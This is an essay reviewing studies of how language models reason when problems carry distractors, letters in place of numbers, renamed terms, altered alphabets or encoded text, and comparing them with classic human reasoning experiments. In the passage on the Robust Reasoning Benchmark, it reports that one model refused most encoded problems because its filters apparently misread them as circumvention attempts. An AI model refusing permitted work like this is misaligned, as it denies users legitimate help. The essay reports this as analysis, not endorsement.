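Building problems from explicit dependencies also avoids arguments about what a questioner meant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a set of problems called GSM-DC. Software first creates a network of quantities and records which others each one depends on. It then chooses one quantity to ask about and traces back everything needed to calculate it. Every other quantity is therefore irrelevant, and the software can add as many as the researchers want.

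Suppose a town has 3 bakeries, one more café than bakeries, and as many bookshops as bakeries and cafés combined. If the question is how many cafés there are, the number of bookshops is irrelevant, even though it depends on the number of cafés. The text states how the quantities are related, so the solver does not have to guess why the bookshops are mentioned.

The researchers tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 irrelevant quantities, using 100 problems per condition. Their main measure, *step accuracy*, counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is right and uses quantities the model has already defined. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant quantity to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

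These drops are large, but the low scores with a single distractor show that the task was already difficult for other reasons. All the arithmetic is modulo 5, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. For instance, 4 + 4 equals 3, and 3 − 4 equals 4. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but failed because it calculated 3 − 4 as 0. Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high, although random guessing among the five possible answers would be right 20% of the time.

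A second measure, *path accuracy*, showed a similar decline. It ignores arithmetic errors but requires a solution to include every necessary quantity and no others. A model that calculated the number of bookshops when it only needed the number of cafés would fail, even if both numbers were correct.

Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, *m*:

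> error rate ∝ *m*^δ

For Grok-3-Beta they give δ ≈ 0.11 on two-step problems and δ ≈ 0.49 on five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. But the second value cannot describe the step-accuracy scores. With that exponent, an error rate of 57% with one distractor would rise to an impossible 215% with 15. The error rate actually rose to 81%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

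Their training experiment provides clearer evidence about the cause. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, on 30,000 problems each. Some copies were trained only on problems without distractors, and others on problems with many. The table shows step accuracy on new problems that were no longer than those used in training.

| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
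|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Both versions could solve the problems when every fact was relevant, but only the version that had practised leaving out irrelevant facts could usually do this in the test. The learned-procedure reading predicts that a model with little such practice will struggle. The result is also evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that further training could not easily fix the weakness.

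On problems that needed 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in the training set, both versions scored below 20% even without distractors. Training with distractors had improved the model's method for problems of familiar length, but that method did not work reliably on longer ones. Frontier models may differ from this 1-billion-parameter model in this respect, and Yang and colleagues did not test any reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1.

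### A crowd of rules with nothing in common

Adding distractors makes a problem longer and can make the necessary facts harder to find. In GSM-DC, the irrelevant quantities share names with the relevant ones, so a solver has to distinguish the same shop in different places, as well as different shops in the same place. This harder search could lower accuracy even if the model can otherwise tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

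Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, made the search much easier. Each of their problems contains a chain of four rules with meaningless names, such as "if *blim* then *torp*" and "if *torp* then *sned*". The model is told that the first condition holds and must decide whether the chain's final conclusion follows. The researchers added between 1 and 128 other rules, which were meant to share no names with the chain. A solver can start from the given fact and follow the matching names from rule to rule until it reaches the end.

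Sixteen open-weight models each attempted 20 problems at every number of irrelevant rules they reached. Several, including Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss:20b, still solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while three others fell to 80%. DeepSeek-R1:14b fell to 65% with 64 rules, and the researchers stopped its run there. That score is 13 correct answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. One of its seven failures was an answer the software could not read.

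The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because the right answer to every one of these problems is "True", and a model that habitually gave that answer would score perfectly without reading the rules. In a separate test, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. The models trained to give short, direct answers almost never chose it, and usually still answered "True". Their perfect scores with 128 distractors are therefore weak evidence that they ignored the distractors.

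The results for gpt-oss:20b and Qwen3.5-9B are more convincing because these models did not simply answer "True" to everything. They chose "Indeterminate" in 73% and 43% of the contradictory problems, respectively, and made no mistakes when 128 irrelevant rules were present. At least for these models, a long list of irrelevant rules need not cause errors when the necessary ones are easy to pick out. However, the chain has only four links, and following it requires little more than matching names.

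### Text that resembles the question

Researchers can test whether similarity matters more than length by adding unrelated text to some copies of a problem and similar-looking text to others. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in the Noise* with seven reasoning models on 11 existing tests. They added a random document, a random conversation or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question. The table shows the results for four of the models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

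| Added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 93.0% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| Random document | 81.3% | 86.7% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| Random conversation | 83.3% | 85.4% | 69.3% | 60.0% |
| Passage resembling the question | 83.2% | 90.0% | 41.4% | 59.3% |

The competition has only 30 problems, so the drops for Gemini and gpt-oss amount to between one and three problems. DeepSeek-R1 lost about two problems with unrelated text and ten with similar text. Qwen lost about seven with each of the three kinds of added text. On this test, then, similar text hurt DeepSeek-R1 much more than unrelated text did, but similarity made little difference to the other models. Similarity did matter for Gemini on BBEH-Mini, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where its score fell from 70.2% to 66.3% with a random document and to 35.2% with a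 similar passage.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the added texts by how similar they were to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of thought. Longer added texts did not lead to longer chains of thought, so the amount of added text probably did not prolong the reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra steps to check whether the similar text is useful. This pattern is easier to explain if the models try to judge relevance and sometimes get it wrong than if shared words simply trigger a wrong answer.

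The headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, exaggerates the typical effect. It comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean (the number of tests divided by the sum of 1 ÷ score), which gives great weight to the lowest score. The model's score on a test of handling shop customers' requests fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that one result pulled the harmonic mean down from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

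Similar text can mislead a model as well as distract it. In several of the 11 tests, a model must find answers in supplied documents, and a passage written to resemble the question could contain a false but believable answer. Lee and colleagues filtered out passages that would help a model, but this doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are harmless. On one of these tests, MultihopRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped from 84% to 33% with similar passages but only to 81% with random documents. If the similar passages contained false evidence, the model's mistake was to rely on a bad source, which is a different failure from using an irrelevant detail, as when a model subtracts five small kiwis.

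## What happens when a problem is put in abstract or unfamiliar form?

Besides adding distractors, researchers can rewrite the problem itself so that the usual words or numbers disappear while the structure stays the same. They may replace numbers with variables, so that Maria bakes *n* rolls instead of 12. They may replace familiar words with invented ones, so that she "glorps" 12 "fims" and the text explains what glorping does. Or they may encode the text, for example by writing every word backwards, so that the problem begins "airaM sekab 21 sllor".

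Each of these changes gives the solver extra work. With variables, the solver has to keep track of a growing formula instead of a single number. With invented words, it has to remember definitions, and with encoded text, it has to decode the problem before solving it. A model that does not reverse the digits will start from 21 rolls, apply the right method and answer 64. A lower score on a rewritten problem may therefore come from the extra work rather than from difficulty with the original problem.

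### Letters in place of numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested seven small open-weight models on 190 word problems that need only addition or subtraction. The models answered one version of the problems that used numbers and another that used letters. Accuracy was lower on the letter version by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 31.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The surface reading predicts a large drop like this.

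However, Barman and colleagues scored the two versions differently. They accepted a numerical answer if it had the right value, but a formula only if it exactly matched the expected one. If the expected formula is *x* + *y*, a model that writes *y* + *x* has solved the problem but may get no credit. They acknowledge this difference in an appendix but don't report how many rejected formulas were equivalent to the expected ones, so the true size of the gap is unknown.

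The effect of worked examples suggests that format accounts for part of it:

| Model | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples | Numbers, no examples | Numbers, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8% | 63.2% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.9% | 39.5% | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.5% | 45.8% | 10.5% | 20.0% |

Five examples raised the score of SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, from almost zero to 46% on the version with letters. They can hardly have taught it to understand word problems, but they could easily have shown it how to write the answer. (With only two operations to choose from, it may also have guessed many of the formulas.)

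In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models 214 problems from GSM8K, along with a list that assigned a letter to each quantity, and accepted any equivalent formula. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of them, or 89%. It directly solved 92% of a matching set with new stories and numbers, so it was almost as good at writing formulas as at finding answers.

The researchers then asked the model to apply its own formulas to the matching problems. It got the right answer for 181 of the 191 problems with correct formulas. When they raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, it got only 90 right. In these failures, the model had found the structure of the problem but miscalculated. The researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning, which may have made the long calculations harder.

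Replacing numbers with letters can even make a problem easier. Barman and colleagues gave models explicit rules with up to five operations. Suppose a rule says to add two quantities, square the result and subtract the first quantity. With 3 and 4, the steps give 7, 49 and 46, and with *a* and *b* they give *a* + *b*, (*a* + *b*)² and (*a* + *b*)² − *a*. The formula gets longer, but the model has no arithmetic to do. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer such questions immediately, it was right 84% of the time with letters and only 28% with numbers. When the prompt listed the steps and asked for the result of each, the model was right 73% of the time with letters and 97% with numbers. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% with letters under the same conditions.

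Barman and colleagues also argue that no finite set of correct answers can show that a model follows a rule. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined a function called "quus" that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit "quus" as well as they fit "plus". The argument applies equally to people, whose past sums are also finite, so it cannot show that models in particular lack rules. But it is a good reason to test models well outside the usual range.

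### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

To separate arithmetic mistakes from wrong choices of method, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested four versions of each problem. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The models had to do one of the following:

- give her earnings, $10
- calculate 12 × (50 ÷ 60), without the story
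- write the expression 12 × (50 ÷ 60), without calculating it
- write the formula *x* × (*y* ÷ 60) for a version with letters

The researchers tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, without a chain of thought, the models were better at writing expressions and formulas than at calculating. Letting them write out their reasoning improved the calculations far more than the formulas. The table gives the average gain for the four models compared this way.

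| Task | Gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Word problem, numerical answer | 62.8 points |
| Calculation only | 58.7 points |
| Word problem with numbers, expression as answer | 17.6 points |
| Word problem with letters, formula as answer | 6.7 points |

Without writing any steps, Llama-3 8B found the right formula for 45.7% of the problems and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8%. Cue words alone would not be enough to solve many of these problems. In one of them, red chickens lay *x* eggs a day each, white chickens lay *y*, and Jerry collects *z* eggs a day in total from a flock with *u* more white chickens than red. The number of red chickens is (*z* − *uy*) ÷ (*x* + *y*), but nothing in the wording suggests subtraction or division.

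Cheng and colleagues accepted equivalent formulas, using GPT-4o-mini to judge equivalence. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 94% of 120 samples. They also tested whether the choice of letters mattered. Reversing the order of the letters or picking them at random lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by three to five points. For Qwen2.5-7B, reversing them made no difference, and picking them at random lowered accuracy by about three points. The models were therefore slightly sensitive to the particular tokens, but they kept most of their ability when the letters changed.

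These results seem to conflict with the large drops in Barman and colleagues' first experiment, but the problems were different. Addition and subtraction are easy for 8-billion-parameter models, so almost any difficulty with letters will make them do worse on the version with letters. Problems with several calculations are hard to answer without written steps, so removing the arithmetic helps. Cheng and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own study. On SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, even their smallest models calculated well, and often did better at calculating than at writing expressions or formulas.

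Letters probably make the problems somewhat harder even with fair scoring. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on the ordinary GSM8K problems by 64.8 points, so it must have scored at least 64.8% on them, but it scored only 56.7% with letters, also using a chain of thought. This fits the result with explicit rules, where the same family of models lost its advantage with letters once it could reduce each numerical step to a single number. All of these experiments used small or medium-sized open-weight models, mostly without extended reasoning, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

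### Planning when every name is nonsense

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to build specified stacks. The problem description lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. *Mystery Blocksworld* replaces the names of the actions and conditions with uninformative ones, so "stack *a* on *b*" might become "wug *a* *b*". The definitions still contain everything a solver needs. A conventional planning program works equally well on both versions because it never uses the meanings of the names.

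In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced, and ran every plan in a simulator. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with every name replaced. It never refused to answer, so refusals cannot explain the drop.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaning. That claim is slightly too strong, because the extra failures included badly formed actions as well as actions that the rules did not allow. Nonsense names may be harder to copy correctly, so a model might have the right plan but write it down incorrectly. The prompt also required the model to return only the plan, which left it little opportunity to work out what the new names meant.

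*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models consistently outperform ordinary models on both the standard and Mystery versions of Blocksworld. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, did very well on both, but its successful Mystery solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than the standard puzzles required. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model did particularly badly on the Mystery version, so a long chain of thought is not enough by itself.

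The best evidence on frontier models comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, and truck deliveries. They made a second version of each task by replacing the names of all actions, conditions and objects with random strings. Many of the tasks were much harder than the usual tests, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

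| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison, which renaming does not affect, solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on tasks where all the names were meaningless. Of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 before renaming and 3 after. GPT-5 fell from 21 to 12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34 to 31. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39, which suggests that a difference of a few tasks may be due to chance.

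The renamed tasks could still be familiar from their structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it often recognised a well-known puzzle this way. For example, it identified Sokoban because something pushed things around a grid. It consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of task and never the other four.

The model lost seven tasks overall in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost many more tasks of the kinds it did not recognise. Even recognising Sokoban without any of its usual words requires more than token-level regularities, because the model has to compare how the actions and objects are related.

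The results for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 fit the older view that models depend heavily on familiar names, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro does slightly worse without them. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have run out of space on some of them. But a model that worked only from associations with particular words could not have solved 231 of the renamed tasks.

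Deciding between the learned-procedure and abstract-computation readings is harder. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. It may also have stock methods for kinds of task that it did not identify by name. The tasks were new, but most of them probably did not require a new kind of solution.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

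A *counterfactual task* keeps familiar words or symbols but changes the rule they follow, which tests something different from changing a name. In base 8, for example, 15 + 4 is 21, because each column goes up to 7 before carrying. A model that has memorised ordinary sums will answer 19, whereas one with a general method for addition can adapt it to base 8.

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles about how different languages form numbers. For example, French expresses 29 as "twenty-nine", while Bengali expresses it as one less than thirty. GPT-4 and o1-mini solved simple puzzles that differed only in the number base, but GPT-3.5 did not.

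The researchers then took ten puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students and replaced the words with invented ones. When they inserted "+" or "×" between the parts of each number, o1-mini solved essentially all the puzzles. It did much worse when the operations were implicit, as they are in "twenty-three", and marking the operations with unfamiliar symbols did not reliably help.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring structure that the text does not state. That is reasonable for o1-mini, but the puzzle versions were not equally hard, because a solver who sees "A B" instead of "A + B" has to discover the operation from the examples. The experiment had no human participants, and the researchers concede that the average person may not find the rules. Telling o1-mini which language a puzzle came from helped it more than explaining that the operations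 were implicit, so it had apparently learned something about these languages that it could use once it was given the name.

Models also sometimes use a familiar method when a prompt supplies an unfamiliar one. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked it to record every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but its recorded steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to its running result at every step and then gave the right answer, 96,460. The model could evidently add five-digit numbers, but it did not do so by following the procedure in the prompt.

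### An alphabet in a new order

In a letter-string analogy, the solver is shown how one string changes and must change another in the same way. If *a b c* becomes *a b d*, then *j k l* should become *j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on a new set of these problems. GPT-3 did better overall. On the simplest problems, its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high as the students'.

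The problems were new, but they used the ordinary alphabet, one of the most familiar sequences in any English corpus. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to people and three GPT models. If *e* and *m* change places, part of the alphabet reads *j k l e n*, and the answer to the problem above is *j k e*. A model that answers *j k m* has used the ordinary alphabet.

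On the simple problems, people still did well with the altered alphabets, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on more complex problems, which were difficult for both people and models even with the normal alphabet.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) similarly compares 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The problems used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or a list of symbols. Children and adults transferred the rules easily to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did not. The Greek result counts especially against the models, because their training text almost certainly included that alphabet, which the children did not know.

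One defence of Webb and colleagues' interpretation is that an altered alphabet adds a second task. The solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count forwards or backwards from there. A model could identify the rule that the last letter moves one place forward and still output the wrong letter. People can look back at the printed alphabet and use a finger to count.

This defence makes failure with a new alphabet weaker evidence against analogical reasoning, but it also means accepting that the models' success with the normal alphabet relied partly on a well-learned sequence. These results resemble those of the cipher experiments, in which GPT-4 often used a method that partly worked but drifted towards familiar text. None of the models in the three letter-string studies was a reasoning model, so the results are best treated as evidence about earlier models.

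### Text that has to be decoded first

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Some replace words with others that are defined in the prompt. Others mix two problems together, reverse the order of words or letters, or write the text in a grid. The numbers, logic and answers stay the same. When the text needs decoding, the prompt includes the method and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it.

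Frontier models mostly remained accurate. On average across the changes, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two open-weight reasoning models did far worse: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy fell by 47% and Nemotron-7B's by 53%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the encoded text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. The score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

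High scores on this test are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model normally has to decode a problem correctly before it can solve it. Roughly,

> accuracy = share of problems decoded correctly × share of those then solved

GPT-5.4 must have done well at both. Familiar token sequences in the prompt can't easily explain its success, since several of the changes broke up nearly all of them. However, the competition problems and their answers were public, so a model that decoded a problem might have reproduced a memorized answer. The benchmark tests new wordings of existing problems, so it cannot show how a model would do on a new problem.

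A low score could come from either part. Golikov and colleagues did not score decoding separately, but two of their grids contain the same problems and can be compared. In the *horizontal snake*, the text runs from left to right on one line and from right to left on the next, so every other line contains ordinary words. In the *vertical snake*, it runs down one column and up the next, so neighbouring letters end up on different lines and no ordinary words remain.

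On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both versions, so it cannot explain Gemini's 34-point drop. If Gemini solved the problems it decoded correctly equally often in both versions, it decoded about two thirds of the vertical ones (65 ÷ 99 ≈ 66%).

Models receive text as tokens, which helps explain why this is difficult. A common word may be a single token, so the model does not directly receive its letters. Reversing the word or spreading it over a grid produces different tokens, and the model has to know how those tokens are spelled to put the word back together. Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on some of the changes that broke words into separate characters. All the models did fairly well when the changes only replaced some words with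 others and left the rest of the text readable.

Some failures may also have come from the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, since the researchers counted any answer that reached it as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Many of its attempts probably ended before it had finished decoding the text and could begin the mathematics.

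Decoding can also make a model less likely to solve a problem by filling its context with earlier work. Golikov and colleagues tested this effect without any encoding by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last one. The accuracy of every open-weight model, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, fell as the number of earlier problems grew, while frontier models held up better. A model might therefore decode a problem perfectly and still be less likely to solve it than if it had received the plain text. Comparing the decoded text with the original would identify the decoding errors. Giving the model its own decoded text in a fresh prompt would then show how many of the remaining errors came from the long context.

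## Do people fail the same tests?

Most of the experiments on altered problems tested only models. Critics take a drop in accuracy as a sign that a model doesn't reason, but few would say that about a person who got a trick question wrong. If people who can plainly reason fail the same tests, failing them isn't enough to show that a person or model can't reason.

### The age of the captain

In *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), the primary-school team at the IREM de Grenoble, an institute for research on mathematics teaching, asked 97 French pupils aged about seven to nine, "A boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Of the 97 pupils, 76 used the numbers to calculate an age, although the team had assumed that children check whether the numbers in a problem fit the question.

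The team then gave similar problems to 13 classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. Of 171 pupils in the same age group, 127 (74%) took the problems seriously. Of 118 pupils in the next two school years, 23 (19%) did. The team also says that about a third of the older pupils gave an age. That figure presumably includes some who calculated an age but found the problem odd.

The children paid some attention to the content. In one class, 28 pupils received two of the problems, one after the other. In the first, 36 sheep are on a boat, 10 fall into the water, and the question is the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has seven rows of four tables, and the question is the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they couldn't solve the first problem and then answered that the teacher was 28.

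Another pupil had to find the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. She chose division because adding and subtracting gave 130 and 120, which seemed too old, while 25 seemed plausible. Kaplinsky's *How old is the shepherd?* describes informal interviews with 32 eighth graders (13- and 14-year-olds) about the same problem. Twenty-four gave a number. Twelve said 25, and nobody multiplied to get 625. Many pupils apparently checked that their answer was a plausible age for a shepherd without checking whether the problem gave enough information to find it.

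Jiménez and Verschaffel link such answers to beliefs that children form from ordinary school problems: every problem has a solution, the solution is a single number, finding it takes calculation, and the calculation uses all the numbers. They gave children in grades 1 to 6 four problems that violated these beliefs. Only 37.9% of responses were correct overall, and 18.3% on the problem with no solution. In *Every word problem has a solution*, Reusser and Stebler (1997) also attribute the behaviour to the way schools use word problems. Their explanation resembles the pragmatic explanation of the kiwi errors, in which the solver assumes the questioner had a reason for including each fact.

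Children can therefore learn from school problems to use every number they are given, just as Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suspected that models had. The Grenoble team was worried that so many pupils had calculated without asking whether the data were relevant, and a model that does this deserves the same criticism. But this mistake doesn't show that the pupils, or the model, cannot reason at all.

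However, the children's error rates are not a baseline for the models, because the kiwi problem can be solved by ignoring one of its numbers, while the captain problem has no answer.

### Knowing which facts matter

*Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information* (Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto, 1999) examines irrelevant details in solvable problems. From 300 Italian fourth graders, the researchers selected 15 who were poor at word problems and 18 who were good at them, with similar ages and vocabulary scores. They read 12 problems aloud and asked the children to recall only the relevant information after each one. In a problem about four friends buying pizzas, for example, the prices were relevant but the word "pizzeria" was not. The children later solved written versions of the same problems without a time limit.

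At the start of the next school year, nearly all the same children underlined the relevant parts of six new written problems.

| | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Problems solved, out of 12 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Relevant information underlined | 95% | 99% |
| Irrelevant information underlined | 31% | 21% |

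The poor solvers could usually underline the relevant facts, and the differences between the groups on this task were not statistically significant. They had difficulty when they had to keep those facts in mind and leave out the others. In another task, they had to remember only the last word of each sentence they heard. They recalled about as many words in total as the good solvers, but three times as many came from earlier in the sentence.

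Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that poor solvers have trouble suppressing irrelevant information. Their results support this for the children's memory, but don't show that it caused the failures in arithmetic. The poor solvers solved only 2.5 of the 12 problems even with the text in front of them. Shi and colleagues compared models' accuracy with and without an irrelevant detail, but Passolunghi and colleagues didn't make that comparison for children. So their study shows that a solver can recognise what matters and still fail, but not how often an irrelevant detail makes a child fail.

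### Four cards

Some of the best-known evidence that people reason unevenly comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver is given the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and must say which cards need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true.

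- **D:** Turn it over, because any number except 3 would break the rule.
- **F:** Leave it, because the rule says nothing about F.
- **3:** Leave it. The rule does not say that only a D can go with a 3, so no letter on the back could break it.
- **7:** Turn it over, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people correctly choose D, but many more add the 3 than the 7. They do much better when the same logic applies to a familiar social rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. Not every realistic rule helps this much. Mathematical training doesn't guarantee success with the letters and numbers, a version that fewer than half of mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved in earlier research.

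Psychologists call such differences *content effects*. People reason more accurately when the content is familiar or supports the correct conclusion. The argument "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid, since the professors who read need not be students. People often accept an argument of the same form if they already believe its conclusion, such as "some students write essays." In one experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

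A problem's content can affect even simple arithmetic. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes research by Gros, Sander and Thibaut in which mathematical experts sometimes failed to see that 14 − 2 = 12 solved a word problem, because their knowledge of the things in the story suggested a different approach.

### The same logic for people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models three kinds of newly written problems. The first required a simple inference, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The second asked whether an argument was valid, and the third was Wason's card task. In the first two, the content supported the correct answer, conflicted with it or consisted of nonsense words. The card task used realistic, arbitrary or nonsense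 rules. The researchers recruited 625 people online and gave each person one problem of each kind. Another 360 people later did the card task with realistic or arbitrary rules. The main comparison included five models, among them GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

On the simple inferences, people and models did well whatever the content. On the validity task, both people and models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Chinchilla and the smaller version of PaLM 2 judged mainly by whether the conclusion was believable. The other models, like people, were also sensitive to whether the argument was valid. On these two tasks, the individual problems that people found harder also tended to be harder for models.

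People had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, they did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models generally did better than people, and two of the larger ones beat chance even with arbitrary rules. Like the slower people, the models did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five models this advantage was only marginally significant.

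Lampinen and colleagues suggest that in both people and models, abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and depend on content. This is a good argument against treating every effect of wording as proof that a solver has no method, which was an assumption in the null hypothesis of Jiang and colleagues' test of token bias. It is weaker evidence against the surface reading, because believable statements are usually also more probable in ordinary text. A model that follows the statistics of its training text would therefore often favour the same conclusions as a person who follows their beliefs.

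The researchers found similar effects in several early Gemini models. They tested no reasoning models, and even asking a strong non-reasoning model to write out its steps could greatly reduce the effect of content on the card task. These results are therefore weak evidence about the size of content effects in 2026 models.

### Could not, or did not?

A person who knows how to multiply will probably fail to work out 7,394 × 586 in their head but succeed with a pencil. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge or ability a person has, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction in the 1960s. Memory limits, distraction or a misunderstood question can all cause poor performance in someone who has the competence. Researchers who allow for this in people should allow for it in models too.

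This defence could excuse any failure, since someone could always claim that a model has the right method but something prevented it from using it. The claim needs evidence of the obstacle other than the error itself. Removing the obstacle should also restore accuracy without teaching the solver the missing skill. Giving people a pencil meets this condition, since it lets them store intermediate results but doesn't teach them to multiply.

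Some excuses for models' failures also hold up. Phi-2 did worse on problems with new names and numbers, but the drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues let a computer do the arithmetic, so the obstacle was probably calculation. GPT-4's failures on the question about Alice's brother are harder to excuse, because it did well on control questions that needed most of the same skills. Anyone who claims GPT-4 has a reliable method for that problem has to explain what else caused its failures.

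Participants might have failed the card task because they weren't trying, so Lampinen and colleagues offered the 360 people in the second group a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus made no significant difference. People who took longer did better, but this doesn't show that too little time caused the failures, since people who are better at logic may also be more willing to keep thinking. Models' gains from writing out their steps are ambiguous too. They were greatest when the prompt contained worked examples of exactly the kind of reasoning required, and those examples may have taught the models what to do.

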